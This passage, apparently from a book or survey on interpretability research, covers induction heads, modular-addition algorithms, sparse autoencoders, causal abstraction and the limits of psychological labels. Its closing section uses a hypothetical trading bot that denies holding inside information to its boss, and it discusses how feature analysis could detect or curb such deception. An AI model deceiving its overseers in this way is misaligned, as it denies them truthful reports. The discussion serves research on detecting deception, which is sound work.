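Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so induction might still be a necessary stage in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on tokens that it could have predicted by induction, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens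 had almost no effect on copying in the first part of training, so the drop in copying came from the choice of tokens.

On 34 few-shot tasks that call for more than copying, the new model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. The ordinary model got some answers right by copying, because the right answer was sometimes also the answer to one of the examples. When the researchers removed such examples, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not require the usual sudden appearance of strong induction heads. A model may still need some induction heads, since the altered training left some weak ones. The main results also come from one training run of each kind.

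### Adding numbers on a clock

An algorithm describes how several operations combine to compute something. The algorithm that small networks use for modular addition is one of the most closely studied in interpretability research. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit. On a clock the limit is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on this kind of sum. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the training data covered only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and the network eventually got all the others right. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

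On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and sine:

10 → (0.5, −0.87)

3 → (0, 1)

Standard trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and this point. Answer 1 scores 1, answer 2 scores 0.87, and answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

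The networks in these studies often use a limit of 59, which puts neighbouring numbers only 6.1° apart. An answer that is off by one would score 0.99, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. On one circle, each number might be 17 places further round than the one before, so an answer that is off by one scores −0.24. An answer that is off by seven scores 0.99 on that circle, because 7 × 17 is 119, or two full turns plus one place, but it scores −0.62 on a circle with steps of 3. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total.

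Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. They found that some networks seem to do something else, which they call the pizza algorithm because it uses points inside the circle. It starts by averaging the coordinates of the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the average is

((0.5 + 0) / 2, (−0.87 + 1) / 2) ≈ (0.25, 0.07)

This point is at 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again. The pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply the two inputs together, which suits networks whose attention is fixed. It has a weakness, because the average is close to the centre when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and the score for the right answer shrinks with it:

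| Sum | Score for the right answer (clock) | Score for the right answer (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

If the numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7, their average is at the centre, so the angle is lost. More circles help here too. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

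They compared this network, which had fixed attention, with one that had ordinary attention. With a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's outputs, and the clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, using a measure where values near 1 mean that distance hardly matters. The value was 0.85 for the ordinary-attention network and 0.17 for the fixed-attention network.

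Even this description doesn't explain how the network doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the block of neurons on every possible input and examining the outputs. Each step of an algorithm is itself a small behaviour of part of the network, and a researcher has to decide when to stop dividing the steps into smaller ones.

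### Is it one algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a higher level. Its account adapts the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

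The theorem works here because 7 × 13 = 91. A prime limit such as 59 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a group of answers close together on one of the circles. On the circle with steps of 17, for example, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours. Neurons for other circles pick out other groups, and the output layer favours the answer that best fits all the groups.

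McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a template that programmers could implement in different ways. It is still specific enough to predict that the number of circles a network needs is only about the logarithm of the limit, so multiplying the limit by ten adds a fixed number of circles. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

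In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that in both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons form a filled disc. Averaging pairs of points on a circle produces a disc, whereas adding their angles would produce only the circle. They found the same geometry across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". In deeper networks, later layers can turn the disc into a circle.

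Measuring more networks can settle whether the first layer contains a disc, but whether two networks that fit the same template share an algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm should include. Someone who wants to predict which sums will be hardest for a network needs more detail than someone who wants to know why it needs so few circles. Researchers have not agreed on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents clock and pizza as alternative algorithms while noting the proposed unification, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still treats the clock as the established account.

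The abstraction problem arises here even though the description uses no psychological terms. Everyone agrees on the inputs, the right answers and every parameter, but they can still disagree about whether there is one algorithm or two.

Knowing what a system computes doesn't reveal its algorithm either. Finding the month five months after October is also modular addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B first adds the numbers as ordinary decimals (10 + 5 = 15) and then converts the result to a month (the third, March). The model uses the same addition mechanism for hours and days.

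A researcher who had tested only months might have named the mechanism "month calculation". That name would describe the mechanism's role in a task, which is the next level of the scale. It would be accurate for that task but too narrow, like "negative name mover" for the head that performs copy suppression. Saying that the model "understands time" would attribute a psychological capacity to it, which none of these measurements establishes.

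### Methods that do not start from a task

Some researchers try to break a network into parts without choosing a task first. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a small number of features. It approximates an activity vector h by

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features at any moment. A common form of training minimises

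‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody has to supply the program with categories such as deception or grammar.

If this method found a model's natural parts, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that small autoencoders miss some information that larger ones capture, so their lists of features are incomplete. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, many of those directions could be split. For example, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither small nor large autoencoders give the one correct list, and Leask and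 colleagues suggest that researchers who keep using the method choose the size that suits their task.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the text researchers train it on. Suppose that omitting a feature adds 1 to the squared error at each token where the feature matters. Omitting it raises the average error by 0.01 if it matters at one token in a hundred, but by only 0.000001 if it matters at one in a million. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will probably leave out the rarer one. A feature that matters only when a model conceals something could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

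Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using the method also means assuming that features are directions and that few are active at once. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic methods for describing features can score well even on random structure, so a convincing description doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's real parts.

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's parameters instead of its activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. For each input, only a few components should be needed to reproduce the network's output, and each component should be as simple as possible. They tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

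The result still depends on the inputs, even when the network's parameters are the same. Imagine a network that doubles one number and triples another. If only one of the numbers is present at a time, splitting the network into a doubling component and a tripling component lets each input use only one of them. If both numbers are always present, every input needs both components, so the goal of using few components gives no reason to split the network. The preference for simple components might still give a reason, but researchers chose that preference.

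Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition do not need a named task, which is an advantage over searching for a circuit. But they still need a collection of inputs and a measure of how well the simplified description preserves either the model's internal activity or its output.

### One network, several explanations

Two explanations can be different and still fit all the evidence. In an invented example, a tiny network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units:

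h₁ = A + B

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

One researcher describes this network as logic: h₁ detects that at least one input is on, h₂ detects that both are on, and the output means "at least one but not both". Another describes it as arithmetic: h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ counts any beyond the first, and the network subtracts twice h₂ from h₁, which gives addition modulo 2.

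They can test these accounts by swapping activity between inputs. They take the value of h₁ from one input and the value of h₂ from another, then check whether the output is what each account predicts:

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Prediction of the logical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | On |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | Off |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |

If an output above 0.5 counts as "on", the logical and arithmetic accounts are both right every time, and the arithmetic account also predicts the exact numbers. If the researchers require exact outputs, the logical account fails in the third row, where it predicts 1 but the network outputs 2. The choice between the accounts therefore depends on how precise the researchers want to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about interpretability in general, and add that researchers have to choose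 what "precise" means.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass swapping tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of that network.

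The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. A researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to a pattern of the network's activity. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing those patterns always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

The test becomes much weaker if any mapping is allowed. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They matched language models with random parameters to an algorithm for the Mary and John task and reached 100% accuracy on the swapping test, although these models cannot do the task.

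This is possible because the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a slightly different pattern of activity, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and supply a replacement pattern that produces the required output. As in the triviality problem for brains, passing the test means little if everything can pass.

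The usual reply is to restrict the mapping, most often by requiring it to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to a fixed set of directions in the network's activity. This restriction is reasonable because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives, so it can easily use information stored this way. But the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which may not always be true. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complicated mapping.

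Researchers can also test a kind of mapping on a random network, as they do with probes, and reject it if it works as well there as on the network being studied. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question to generalization and prediction, which suggests preferring mappings that still work on inputs not used to build them.

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well. They describe a sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in some respects. If its assumptions hold, it is guaranteed to find the concepts that vary between the texts, though not their order or scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in those pairs. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond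 differently to a magnet. More varied experiments can rule out some explanations, even if several remain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network that generalizes contains a single correct explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if the intermediate results it predicts match the network's activity at each layer, for inputs from a given collection. This is a stricter standard than matching outputs. In the dispute about modular addition, for example, an account that put the sum of the angles in the first layer would fail if the activity there formed a disc. Researchers could test an abstract template this way only if it specified intermediate results.

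The stricter standard rules out many explanations that only reproduce the right answers, but some alternatives remain because researchers still choose the inputs and decide how close a match has to be. Having several explanations matters only if they disagree about something a researcher wants to predict, such as the output for an input nobody has tried.

### New words for a model's concepts

If existing words bring in unwanted assumptions, researchers could invent new ones, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so people need new words to refer to a model's concepts and to teach the model human ones.

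They demonstrated the idea by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's vector, using examples of the responses the word should produce. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

A new word doesn't carry the associations of "fear" or "planning", which makes it easier to notice what the evidence supports. But the examples that researchers use to train the word determine its meaning, so if two laboratories use different examples, the same word may mean different things in each. This resembles Bridgman's proposal to define a concept by the operation that measures it, and it has the same drawback, because people usually want a word to apply beyond the original examples. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this and recommend words that are general enough to reuse but still precise. Researchers would have to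 find that balance by testing each word in new situations.

A researcher who invents a word for a pattern of activity has to explain the word to other people. They could do this without a psychological label by describing when the pattern occurs and what it changes, but they would still have to mention some behaviour.

### What such descriptions leave unanswered

Researchers can often describe a mechanism without psychological labels. They can show that an attention head copies a token or that a network adds angles without holding any view about machine minds, and their claims are clearer as a result.

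Describing a mechanism without referring to behaviour at all is much harder. McDougall and colleagues came close when they used head 10.7's parameters to work out which tokens it would suppress, but they were still describing the head's possible effects on the output. A description that mentioned no inputs or outputs would be a list of parameters, with nothing to show which were more important.

This dependence on behaviour is less troubling than dependence on a psychological label, because researchers can publish the inputs they used and others can try different ones. The main drawback is that a claim about a mechanism holds only for the kinds of input someone has tested, unless there is another reason to extend it.

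Leaving out psychological labels is a greater limitation when people want to know whether a model deceives. Suppose researchers study the trading bot that denies having inside information. They find a group of features that is active when the boss doesn't know about the tip and inactive when the boss does. Suppressing these features reduces the bot's denials from 80% to 10%. This would be a valuable result, which a developer could use to monitor the bot or change its behaviour.

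The result alone wouldn't show that the bot deceives its boss, because a model that was only playing a role could produce it too. Researchers would have to propose a testable difference between role-play and deception, for instance that a deceptive model also misleads people outside the role, and then argue that this difference is what "deception" means.
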